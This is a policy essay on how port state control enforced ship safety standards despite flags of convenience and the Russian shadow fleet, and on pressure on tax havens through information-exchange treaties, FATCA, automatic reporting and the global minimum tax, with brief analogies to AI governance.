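Port inspectors have more direct power over foreign ships than FATF has over foreign governments, because a cargo ship must eventually dock somewhere. Since 1982, European countries have used their ports to enforce safety rules on ships whose own governments barely enforce them, without asking those governments for permission. This has worked fairly well for most of the world's merchant fleet, but badly for hundreds of old tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil despite sanctions, because they can trade without entering a European port.

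### Why a ship has a flag

No country owns the high seas, so the law of a ship's flag state governs what happens on board there. The flag state is the country where the owner has registered the ship. According to Bloomberg, the flag also works like a passport that gets the ship into friendly ports.

Article 91 of the *UN Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982) lets each state decide which ships it will register, but adds that "there must exist a genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 94 requires the state to keep a register of its ships, exercise effective control over them and their crews, and make sure that they are safe at sea.

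Many owners register their ships under a flag of convenience, the flag of a state with which they have little connection, often for lighter rules. An open registry is one that accepts foreign-owned ships. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* reports that American owners used Panama's open registry before the United States entered the Second World War. The US Neutrality Act kept American-flagged ships out of the war zone, so the owners supplied the European allies under the Panamanian flag. After the war, lower taxes and lighter regulation drew many more ships to Panama, Liberia and Honduras.

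Open registries now dominate world shipping. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) gives the capacity of the three largest at the start of 2026 in deadweight tons, which measure how much a ship can carry. The shares below use the world total of 2.53 billion tons from Schuler's *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (2026).

| Registry | Million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet |
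|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 17.7% |
| Panama | 350 | 13.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 12.6% |

The largest shipowners are in Greece, China and Japan. A company based in the United States runs Liberia's registry. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) puts Liberia's maritime revenue at about $30 million this year, or less than $5,000 for each of its 6,167 ships. The amount per ship is very little for an owner, but the total is useful to a poor government, so Liberia has a good reason to keep owners happy.

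### The genuine link

Requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state might have prevented flags of convenience, but nobody has settled what the phrase means. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, traces it to a 1956 draft by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Under that draft, the link mattered to whether other states had to recognise a ship's nationality. Two years later, governments kept the phrase but dropped this consequence. The United Nations (1986) tried again with a convention on ship registration, but too few states ratified it for it to enter into force.

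An international court then removed most of what remained of the requirement for a genuine link between a ship and its flag state. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the nationality of a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the ship's owner. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the link exists to make flag states do their duty and does not give other states grounds for challenging a registration. A state that suspects a flag state of neglecting its ships can report the matter to that same state.

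Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the tribunal was right. By his figure, more than 70% of the world's fleet sails under open registries, and a ruling for Guinea could have put the nationality of all those ships in doubt. He also thinks ownership is a poor test of control. The Marshall Islands runs a respected registry with a few offices in shipping centres, help from private surveyors and the power to strike bad ships off the register.

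### Inspection in port

On 16 March 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker owned by an American oil company, lost its steering in a storm off Brittany. It ran aground and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil onto the French coast. In this example of the permissive-jurisdiction problem, Liberia had the main legal responsibility for the tanker's condition, but French fishermen and hotel owners suffered most of the damage.

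Several North Sea governments had just agreed to check working conditions on ships that visited their ports. The spill pushed them toward a wider agreement that also covered safety and pollution. In 1982, fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), a voluntary agreement to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. It now has 27 member countries, including Canada (Paris MoU, 2026). The members suspended Russia in May 2022. Eight similar agreements cover other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

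Port state control is the inspection and possible detention of foreign ships by the state whose port they enter. It works because a port is part of a country's territory. A foreign ship may pass along the coast without permission, but it must accept the state's conditions to enter port. *Flags of Convenience* (1978), a law journal article from the year of the spill, had already argued that minimum standards for every ship mattered much more than the old dispute over genuine links between ships and their flag states.

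The standards come from conventions negotiated at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, an agency that some people want to copy for AI. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so a shipowner could escape the main pollution convention, even in members' ports, by registering in a country that had not joined. To prevent this, the convention has a "no more favourable treatment" clause, which requires members to apply its rules to ships from non-member states as far as necessary to deny them an advantage. The main safety and labour conventions have similar clauses.

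An inspector in Antwerp who finds a broken oil filter doesn't need to ask whether the flag state joined the convention. Even if that state never consented to the rule, its ships must follow it to trade with Belgium, so an owner gains nothing there by registering a ship in a state outside the convention.

### Risk profiles and lists of flags

Inspectors cannot check every ship thoroughly, so the Paris MoU gives each one a risk profile based on factors such as its age, type, operator and past inspections. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, while low-risk ships can go two or three years. Inspectors can make the owner fix a fault, and they can detain the ship until it is fixed. If a ship keeps getting detained, members can ban it from all their ports. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections in 2025, of which 9,879 found at least one fault.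 The inspections led to 688 detentions and 19 bans.

The flag also affects the risk profile. Each year the Paris MoU puts flags on a white, grey or black list according to their detentions over the previous three years. It starts from the assumption that 7% of inspections end in detention and allows for luck. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

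A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. Panama had 5,731 inspections, which puts its limits at 433 and 369. It had 338 detentions, so it is on the white list.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
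| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Sierra Leone has a slightly lower detention rate than Panama but a worse place on the lists, because its 172 inspections are too few to rule out chance. The 7% benchmark is also lenient, since only about 4% of all inspections over those three years ended in detention. Panama is well above that average and still on the white list. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

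Despite its faults, this list has a more certain effect than FATF's. A bank may ignore a country's place on the grey list, but a bad flag directly increases how often inspectors board a ship. Owners of good ships therefore have a reason to avoid such a flag, and a registry that wants their business has a reason to remove its worst ships.

### One voyage to Rotterdam

Suppose a 22-year-old tanker flying the Comoros flag is due to carry 80,000 tonnes of crude oil from Algeria to Rotterdam. Its hull is badly corroded and its fire pumps do not work. The registry took the owner's fee but did not inspect the ship.

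The owner still needs certificates from a classification society, a private organisation that surveys hulls and machinery. Strict flag states use these societies too, because few governments have enough surveyors of their own. A competent surveyor would refuse to renew the tanker's certificates until the owner replaced the corroded steel.

Insurance is the next obstacle. An international convention on oil pollution requires tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to have cover for a spill, and member states must enforce this for any such tanker that uses their ports, whatever its flag. Insurers usually want a reputable society to have approved the ship, so an owner who loses that approval will probably lose the insurance as well.

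If the tanker reaches Rotterdam anyway, Dutch inspectors can look up its record in the members' shared database. If they board it and find that the fire pumps don't work, they can detain it. The owner then has to pay for the repairs and the berth while the ship earns nothing. A ban would be worse for the owner, since it would also keep the ship out of Hamburg, Marseille and every other port in the region.

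These checks are not fully independent. The insurer relies on the classification society, but the owner pays that society and can look for a more lenient one. The Paris MoU therefore rates the societies as well as the flags. In 2025 it put three of them in its low category and found that their share of the blame for serious faults remained high. Port inspectors matter so much because the owner does not choose them.

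### Whether ships became safer

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre studied how open registries affect safety, labour and environmental standards. She found that open registries adopted better standards when somebody could exclude their ships from something valuable, such as a port or a market. Traditional maritime countries relaxed some of their own rules to keep owners from leaving. Many standards ended up somewhere in the middle, with neither a race to the bottom nor a general rise to the level of the strictest countries.

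The big open registries have become more respectable. The Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each have at most one bad mark out of 19 in the 2025–2026 flag table of the International Chamber of Shipping, a trade body for shipowners, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Shipowners are not neutral judges of the flags they use, but the Paris MoU also has all five on its white list. Liberia's ships average 12.6 years old, and its registry has attracted 28% of newly built tonnage over the past two years, so it evidently competes for good ships as well as cheap ones.

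Ship losses have also fallen. MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026), citing a review by the insurer Allianz, reports 43 total losses worldwide in 2025, or about one ship in 2,700. In the early 1990s, more than 200 ships were lost each year. Port inspections can explain only part of this decline, because satellite navigation, better weather forecasts and double hulls for tankers arrived in the same decades. The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific, claims a strong correlation between its detention rate and a falling casualty rate, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But both rates could have fallen because owners scrapped old ships.

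Detention rates are hard to interpret because inspectors pick the ships they expect to be bad. The rate rises if they get better at picking, even when the fleet as a whole has not changed. The recent figures are still a little worrying. The Paris MoU's rate fell from 3.9% in 2017 to 3.0% in 2019 but was 4.2% in 2025, and its analysts found no single kind of fault behind the increase. In the Black Sea the rate reached 6.78%, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

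Inspectors can also use their power for purposes unrelated to safety. In early 2026 Panama removed a Hong Kong company from two ports at the Panama Canal, and Chinese ports began detaining many more Panamanian-flagged ships. The chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission called this a "weaponization" of port inspections, according to The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships*. China denied targeting the flag and blamed the detentions on incidents between Panamanian-flagged ships and fishing boats. Detentions soon dropped, but many owners had already begun to leave the flag.

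By September, Panama's fleet was 15% smaller by gross tonnage than at the end of 2025, and the Marshall Islands' fleet had overtaken it. Panama had also stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers over 15 years old, so the Chinese inspections were not the only cause. Even so, a major trading country seems to have badly hurt a registry within a few months. Port states can use such inspections against governments that have annoyed them as well as against careless registries.

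### The shadow fleet

If the same corroded tanker loads at a Russian port on the Baltic, sails past Denmark and delivers its oil to India, it never stops at a port where a European inspector could test its fire pumps. The Russian port operator wants the oil shipped, the Indian refiner wants it at a good price, and neither has much reason to insist on a Western insurer.

Tankers like this make up the shadow fleet, which mostly carries sanctioned oil in old and often badly maintained ships with obscure owners. North Korea and Iran had used such ships for years, but the fleet grew greatly after Western governments capped the price of Russian crude at the end of 2022. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an Allianz estimate of about 600 tankers, roughly 17% of the world's tanker fleet, involved in more than 50 incidents. The Paris MoU acknowledges that its regular inspections don't cover ships that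 pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port.

Western governments tried to take away these ships' flags. Panama and other cooperative registries removed hundreds, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*. The owners responded by moving their ships from one registry to another, a practice called flag-hopping. Shipping Telegraph reports that 134 ships changed flag within three months of coming under sanctions, and 85 changed at least twice within six months. Some joined registries that had hardly any large ships before. Windward, a maritime data company, counted 38 sanctioned tankers in Equatorial Guinea's registry this year, 36 of which had joined in 2026.

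Other ships fly false flags, meaning that the country they name never registered them, sometimes because a fraudster has set up a fake registry with a convincing website. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that Windward has found 22 fake registries, including one that used the name of Matthew Island, which is uninhabited and lies in the Pacific. The IMO listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025 and 580 by the second quarter of 2026. *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), a study by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, reports that 113 falsely flagged ships carried Russian oil worth €4.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025.

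These ships also avoid the other two checks on the voyage to Rotterdam, by a classification society and an insurer. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reports that 356 of the 529 ships then on the IMO's list had no classification society. A false flag voids a ship's insurance, according to an expert quoted in GTR's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*. If one of these ships runs aground in Denmark, Danish taxpayers will probably pay for the cleanup.

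### Boarding ships at sea

A false flag makes a ship stateless, so the ship loses the protection of a real flag state and coastal states can board it. European navies and coastguards started boarding such ships. PISM's *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026) counts 18 actual or attempted interventions against tankers between December 2024 and August 2026, mostly by France and Sweden.

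False flags soon became much less common in the Russian trade. CREA counted 101 shadow tankers with false flags in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. PISM cites a higher CREA peak of 138 in July 2025 but also reports that the number has fallen by more than half. In July 2026, for the first time, every tanker that loaded oil at a Baltic port had a valid flag.

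Many owners had switched to the Russian flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, Russia's registry took in 107 of these ships, 93 of them already under sanctions. The share of shadow-fleet exports travelling under the Russian flag rose from 11.6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19.5% in the first quarter of 2026, according to KSE Institute (2026), a research group in Kyiv. A Russian-flagged tanker is not stateless, so Europeans lose their best legal reason for boarding it, as ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) points out. The Russian navy might also defend the ship.

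In September 2025, for example, French forces intercepted the tanker *Boracay* off Saint-Nazaire, and it was out of service for two months. A French court sentenced its captain in his absence to a year in prison. In January the ship was back in service under the Russian flag and a new name, *Phoenix*.

Some tankers also changed their routes. After Britain detained the *Smyrtos* in June 2026, some began to avoid British waters. After Sweden detained several ships, more tankers sailed close to Germany, which was less strict. PISM concludes that the interventions raised costs and risks for the shadow fleet but did not cause a lasting reduction in its trade. In June 2026, shadow tankers under sanctions still carried 54% of Russia's seaborne oil, according to CREA's *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). Tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and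 allied countries carried another 43%, so Western companies still have some influence over much of the trade.

Governments have not closed the gap in registration itself. In April 2026 an IMO committee approved guidelines to help registries check who owns a ship and whether its papers are genuine. The guidelines are voluntary, and Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* notes that no binding international framework governs registration. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes a stronger remedy, arguing that if a flag state knowingly shelters the shadow fleet, other states may refuse to recognise its exclusive authority over those ships. This would help against the Comoros or Cameroon but would be dangerous to try against Russia.

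### Why ports could replace consent

European governments could raise the standard of Liberian ships without Liberia's permission because they controlled ports that most shipowners needed. Fourteen countries were enough to start. A rule on dangerous AI could work in a similar way if developers depended on something that a few careful states controlled, although copied model weights can spread without passing through a checkpoint like a port.

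The shipping case is a weaker argument against broad agreement than it first appears, because port inspection relied on such agreement. Nearly every important flag state had already joined the main safety convention, so inspectors were mostly enforcing rules that governments had accepted but neglected. The "no more favourable treatment" clause covered ships from the few states that had not joined. Detaining ships under rules that only fourteen European countries had accepted would have been much harder to justify, and other regions might not have copied the system.

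Port control also worked because careless owners wanted the same customers as careful ones. The shadow fleet's owners have other customers. Russia supplies the cargo, the loading port and, if necessary, the flag. India alone bought €4.5 billion of Russian crude in June 2026. India never accepted the Western sanctions, so its purchases are weak evidence about whether it would tolerate unsafe ships if no sanctions were involved. But the tankers that evade the sanctions also evade the safety checks. In March the *Arctic Metagaz*, a gas carrier that had moved to the Russian flag, exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board. Russia sent no salvage team, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the wreck.

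## Pressure on tax havens

Money can move to a laxer country much more easily than a tanker can avoid a strict port, so tax havens are a harder test of what pressure can achieve. A tax haven is a country or territory that helps foreigners pay less tax than they would at home. In 2009 the large economies made havens sign treaties on sharing bank information, and much of the hidden money seems to have moved to havens that had signed fewer of them. Two later reforms, automatic exchange of bank data and a global minimum tax on companies, have worked better. But the United States does not take part in the main system for exchanging bank data and has won its companies an exemption from most of the minimum tax.

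### What a haven sells

Individuals use tax havens mainly for secrecy. A French bank reports its customers' investment income to the French tax office, so a household that saves there cannot hide that income. For decades, Swiss banks reported nothing to France, so the tax office had to rely on households to declare their income honestly. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an estimate that havens held about 8% of the world's household financial wealth, or around $6 trillion.

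Companies use tax havens to get a lower tax rate. A drug company can transfer its patents to a subsidiary in Bermuda, which then charges the company's French and German subsidiaries for using them. Those payments reduce the taxable profit in France and Germany and increase the profit in Bermuda, although the laboratories and the patients are in Europe.

A small state can gain from very low tax rates because it has little existing tax revenue to lose. Suppose its own companies earn $1 billion a year and pay 25%. Cutting the rate to 5% costs the government $200 million, but if foreign companies then book $10 billion of profit there, it collects $500 million from them. A country whose own companies earn $1 trillion would lose $200 billion from the same cut and could never attract enough foreign profit to make up for it.

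The last haven to reform may do best, since it picks up the customers that the others turn away. It earns money from being the weak link, whereas the least careful country in Hirshleifer's examples of weakest-link goods suffers along with everyone else.

### The list of 2000

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a report on harmful tax competition in 1998. Switzerland and Luxembourg, two members whose banks held a lot of secret money, abstained from approving it. In June 2000 the OECD named 35 tax havens, none of them a member, and threatened them with countermeasures if they did not reform. Six others, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, had stayed off the list by promising reform in advance.

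The campaign lost much of its force a year later, when the new Bush administration refused to support an effort to influence other countries' tax rates. The OECD narrowed its main demand to sharing information. Most havens promised to share it, but many did so on the condition that rivals such as Switzerland did too. Each could then wait for the others. Johannesen and Zucman report that most havens declined to sign information treaties until 2008.

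### Twelve treaties each

The financial crisis left rich countries with large deficits and little patience for tax evasion. In April 2009 the OECD said each haven should have at least 12 treaties to exchange tax information, and listed 42 havens that had fewer. The G20 group of large economies threatened those havens with sanctions. Within five days every haven had agreed to sign 12 treaties, and by the end of the year havens had signed more than 300.

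Havens could reach the target without giving up much. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, and a treaty between Jersey and the British Virgin Islands does not help the French tax office. A full network linking 52 havens with every other country and territory would have needed about 11,000 treaties.

The treaties also required a haven to share information only if another government requested it. To make a request, France had to name a particular taxpayer and already have good grounds for suspicion, which was difficult when the evidence was in a secret account. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties, although a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

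### Where the deposits went

After France and Switzerland agreed in August 2009 to share bank information, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had not agreed to share information with France.

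Johannesen and Zucman tested whether other evaders had the same idea. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from central banks, gave them confidential figures on who held deposits where, such as French residents' deposits in Switzerland. The figures covered 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. To estimate the effect of a treaty, they used the model

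log(Dᵢⱼ) = α + β × Signedᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ + θ

where Dᵢⱼ is the deposits of country i's residents in haven j in a given quarter and Signed is 1 if the two have a treaty by then and 0 otherwise. The term γ absorbs permanent features of each pair, such as distance or a common language, and θ absorbs whatever affected all pairs in that quarter, such as the financial crisis. The coefficient β therefore compares deposits before and after a treaty with deposits in pairs that had none.

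Johannesen and Zucman estimated β at −0.116, which means a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Many of these deposits belonged to companies, which had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned about half of the money, as the researchers think likely, the evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22%.

However, the money stayed offshore, and total deposits in the 18 havens that report to the Bank for International Settlements remained at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard, grew by 60%, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%. Each additional treaty that a country like France signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, but had no such effect in havens that did. The increase was 1.8% in havens that also stayed out of a European scheme for taxing interest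 earned by foreigners.

These figures suggest that if each treaty had the same effect, a haven without one would hold about 15% more French deposits after France signed treaties with 12 other havens (1.012¹² ≈ 1.15). Havens therefore had a reason to sign as few treaties as possible. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that a single agreement covering all havens at once would work better than signing treaties one at a time.

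Two checks make it more likely that the treaties caused the movement of deposits. Countries had not tended to sign treaties with havens where their residents' deposits were already growing more slowly. Deposits that banks hold with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not react to the treaties.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence that treaties reduced deposits. Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect the shift between havens once they controlled for year-to-year changes in each haven and each depositor's country. Some of the money that went to Hong Kong may have followed Asia's growth. The data also omit shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks. A Frenchman who owned a Swiss account through a shell company in Panama appears in the figures as Panamanian, and people like him may have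 reacted much more strongly to the treaties. The study is therefore more convincing about the direction in which money moved than about the amount.

### A 30% penalty on banks

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which put pressure on the banks themselves. It requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it interest, dividends or certain other income from the United States must withhold 30% and send it to the American tax authorities. A Zurich bank that refused would lose $3 million a year if it received $10 million a year in dividends on American shares.

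Few banks of any size can do without American investments, so the United States could use access to them as a chokepoint. Many countries' secrecy laws prevented banks from making such reports, so the banks could not obey both their own government and Washington. More than 100 governments eventually signed agreements with the United States that let their banks comply. FATF listing is supposed to produce similar pressure, but here the penalty for refusing is fixed by law and does not depend on how other banks react.

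European governments wanted the same data about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, under which a bank identifies its foreign customers and reports their balances and income to its government every year. That government passes the data to each customer's home country without waiting for a request. Banks must also find out who controls certain shell companies, which makes it harder for a French owner to hide behind a Panamanian company. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands.

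### What automatic exchange achieved

Automatic exchange of information reduced bank deposits in tax havens. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, OECD, 2019) associates it with a fall of 22%. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimates a fall of a little over a tenth.

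Neither figure includes people who left their money where it was but began to declare it. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, which Zucman helped to write, estimates that households' offshore wealth is still around a tenth of world GDP, but that only about a quarter of it now escapes tax, down from nearly all of it ten years earlier. These shares are rough because no one can observe undeclared wealth directly, but they suggest much more progress than the treaties of 2009 had made.

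Some money moved into assets that the standard does not cover. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, found that investors from countries taking part in the exchange bought more British property through offshore companies. They estimate that about a quarter of the money leaving havens went into property, which banks do not report. Even when a rule binds every country, evaders can escape it if they can switch to an asset it does not cover.

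Casi and colleagues also found signs that money was moving to the United States, which never joined the Common Reporting Standard. Under its FATCA agreements, the United States sends some governments information on interest paid to their residents, but not their account balances, and it does much less than other countries to identify the foreigners behind shell companies. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, ranked it as the largest supplier of financial secrecy in 2022. Other governments have not charged American banks 30% for withholding the data, presumably because losing access to American finance would hurt them more.

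This result counts against the claim that coverage has to be universal. The world's largest financial market stayed out, yet evasion through the traditional havens seems to have fallen by more than half. But bank secrecy does damage one account at a time, so each haven that reforms reduces the harm. A single open release of a dangerous model does most of its damage at once, so one large holdout is a more serious problem with AI.

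### The global minimum tax

Companies use tax havens more for low taxes than for secrecy, and often legally. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax wherever they book a profit. By January 2026 more than 65 countries had begun to implement the agreement, called Pillar Two, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

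If a company pays less than 15% in some country, governments can charge a top-up tax for the difference. The amount is

(15% − tax rate paid there) × (profit − substance exclusion)

The substance exclusion exempts some of the profit a company earns from real activity. Once a transition period ends in 2033, the exclusion will equal 5% of the company's payroll in the country plus 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment there.

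Take a European firm that books 100 of profit through a mailbox company in a haven with no corporate tax. The mailbox company has no staff or buildings, so the top-up is 15. The law firm Fenwick explains who may collect it. The haven has the first claim, then the country of the parent company, and finally other countries where the group has subsidiaries:

| Situation | Who collects | Top-up tax on 100 of profit |
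|---|---|---|
| Haven has its own top-up tax | The haven | 15 |
| Haven has none, but the parent's country applies the rules | The parent's country | 15 |
| Neither does, but other countries with subsidiaries apply the rules | Those countries | 15 |

If the firm's home country taxes profits at 25%, moving 100 of profit to the haven used to save the firm 25. Now it saves 10, the same as moving the profit to any country that charges 15%. The haven's zero rate gives the firm no extra benefit, even if the haven never agreed to the rules. Tax authorities can enforce the rules without entering the haven, because they can reach the parent and its other subsidiaries.

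Suppose a real factory also earns 100 but pays 500 in wages and has buildings and machines worth 1,000. The exclusion is 5% of 1,500, or 75, so the top-up is only 15% of 25, or 3.75. Countries can therefore still use very low taxes to attract factories. Profits from intangible assets, such as patents and brands, are the easiest to move, and the Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* notes that the tax falls most heavily on them.

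### Havens that raised their taxes

The order of collection gives a haven a good reason to charge the tax itself. If it leaves its rate at zero, the companies still pay 15 percent, but to another government. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax until 2025, collected 291 million Bermuda dollars from its new one in the 2025–26 financial year, according to its government. That is over 50 percent more than it had budgeted, and about US$4,500 per resident.

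Guernsey also expects its company tax receipts to far exceed early estimates (Guernsey Press, *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates*, 2026). The island's treasury chief said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the tax (quoted in Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Ireland expects the 15% rate to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year over the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

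These windfalls do not show that companies have stopped shifting profits. A tax columnist quoted by Speck argues that a better test is whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift. The OECD working paper *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* offers some evidence on the first point by comparing companies just above and just below the €750 million threshold. According to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ, the OECD found that companies above the threshold paid higher effective rates, with little sign that they cut investment or jobs. The OECD estimates that the tax raised €79–109 billion in its first year, or 2.4–3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts.

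*Pillar 2 Revenue Intake Falls Short Of Predictions, OECD Says* (Olivo, 2026) reports that revenue was lower than expected. The new estimate is roughly $90–124 billion a year, down from the $155–192 billion the OECD forecast in early 2024. Companies near the threshold may behave differently from the technology and drug giants that shift the most profit. It is too early to tell whether investment will suffer, because a company that has just built a factory will not move it in the first year of a new tax.

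### An exemption for American companies

The Biden administration negotiated the 2021 agreement, but Congress never enacted it. Other countries' top-up rules could still apply to American companies, since most of them have subsidiaries in Europe. President Trump declared on taking office in January 2025 that the deal would have "no force or effect" in the United States. His administration threatened retaliatory taxes against countries that applied it to American firms, according to Michael West Media's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries*.

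The threat soon became specific when a tax bill before Congress included a new tax on investors and companies from countries whose taxes Washington considered unfair. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from much of the minimum tax, and American lawmakers agreed to drop the new tax in return, as RSM US's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* describes. The United States then pressed reluctant countries to accept the deal, and all 147 members of the OECD-led body that oversees the rules did so on 5 January 2026.

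Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) explains that, under this "side-by-side" arrangement, groups with an American parent no longer pay the top-up taxes that a parent's country or other subsidiaries' countries would collect. The justification is that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits enough. Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their tax systems qualify, but the accounting network RSM reports that only the United States qualified when the deal was made.

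The exemption covers financial years from 2026 onward. Grant Thornton's *OECD side by side Pillar 2* notes that American groups get no such relief for 2024 and 2025, and must still pay any top-up tax that a haven collects for itself. Countries with minimum-tax laws have committed to applying the new terms, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Some need to change their laws first, and Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that officials expected this to take time. The package also includes a later review of whether competition remains fair.

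American law is more lenient in one important respect, because it pools a company's foreign profits. Suppose an American group books 100 in a haven with no tax and another 100 in a country that charges 25%. In simplified form, the United States taxes the combined 200 at 12.6%, which is 25.2, and gives a credit for 90% of the foreign tax, which is 22.5, so the group owes 2.7. A European group with the same profits would owe a top-up tax of 15 on the haven's 100 alone. A separate American minimum tax of 15% on the very largest companies also applies to their combined worldwide profits.

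This gives some havens a reason to return to a zero tax rate. City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* notes that a haven cannot offer a lower rate to American groups alone, because its top-up tax would then no longer count under the international rules. But a haven that serves mostly American companies could abolish its top-up tax. No other country would collect the 15 percent it gave up, so the haven would regain its old advantage from being permissive. Bermuda and Guernsey have no reason to do this while the tax is raising revenue, unless a rival does it first.

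Milin and Georges of the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns against tax havens, argue in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the deal is flawed but better than abandoning the tax. That seems right, because a European company still gains nothing extra from a zero rate, and an American company still pays 15% in any haven that keeps its own top-up tax.

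Unlike the forty-two small havens that gave in to the G20's threats within five days in 2009, the United States threatened the other governments and got them to change the rules. Any agreement on AI would face a harder version of this problem, because the United States and China are both the most capable jurisdictions and the hardest to coerce.

### The European Union's list

The EU has kept its own blacklist of tax havens since 2017. Member states are supposed to apply at least one defensive measure to listed places, such as denying companies tax deductions for payments made there. Since the revision of 9 October 2026, the list has had eight names: American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu. The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (2026) reports that Panama came off after more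 than six years, having reformed a rule that exempted some foreign income from tax. Vietnam came off after eight months.

Panama's reform suggests that the list has some influence on small and middle-sized countries. Critics object mainly to the places it leaves out. The Council of the EU's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* states that the list covers only places outside the EU, so Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands cannot appear on it. Bou Mansour's *EU losing €8 billion to UK tax haven empire* reports that British-linked havens again dominated the Tax Justice Network's index of corporate havens in November 2026. In the 2021 edition, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Bermuda took the first three places and the Netherlands came fourth. None of the four is on the EU's list. The index differs so much from the EU's list partly because it gives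 weight to how much business a haven attracts, while the list names places that failed to meet particular standards.

Three of the eight jurisdictions on the EU's list are American territories, but the United States itself is not listed. In earlier versions, the EU included Guam and American Samoa because they did not exchange bank data automatically and had not joined an updated convention on tax cooperation, either themselves or through the United States, whose Senate had not ratified the update.

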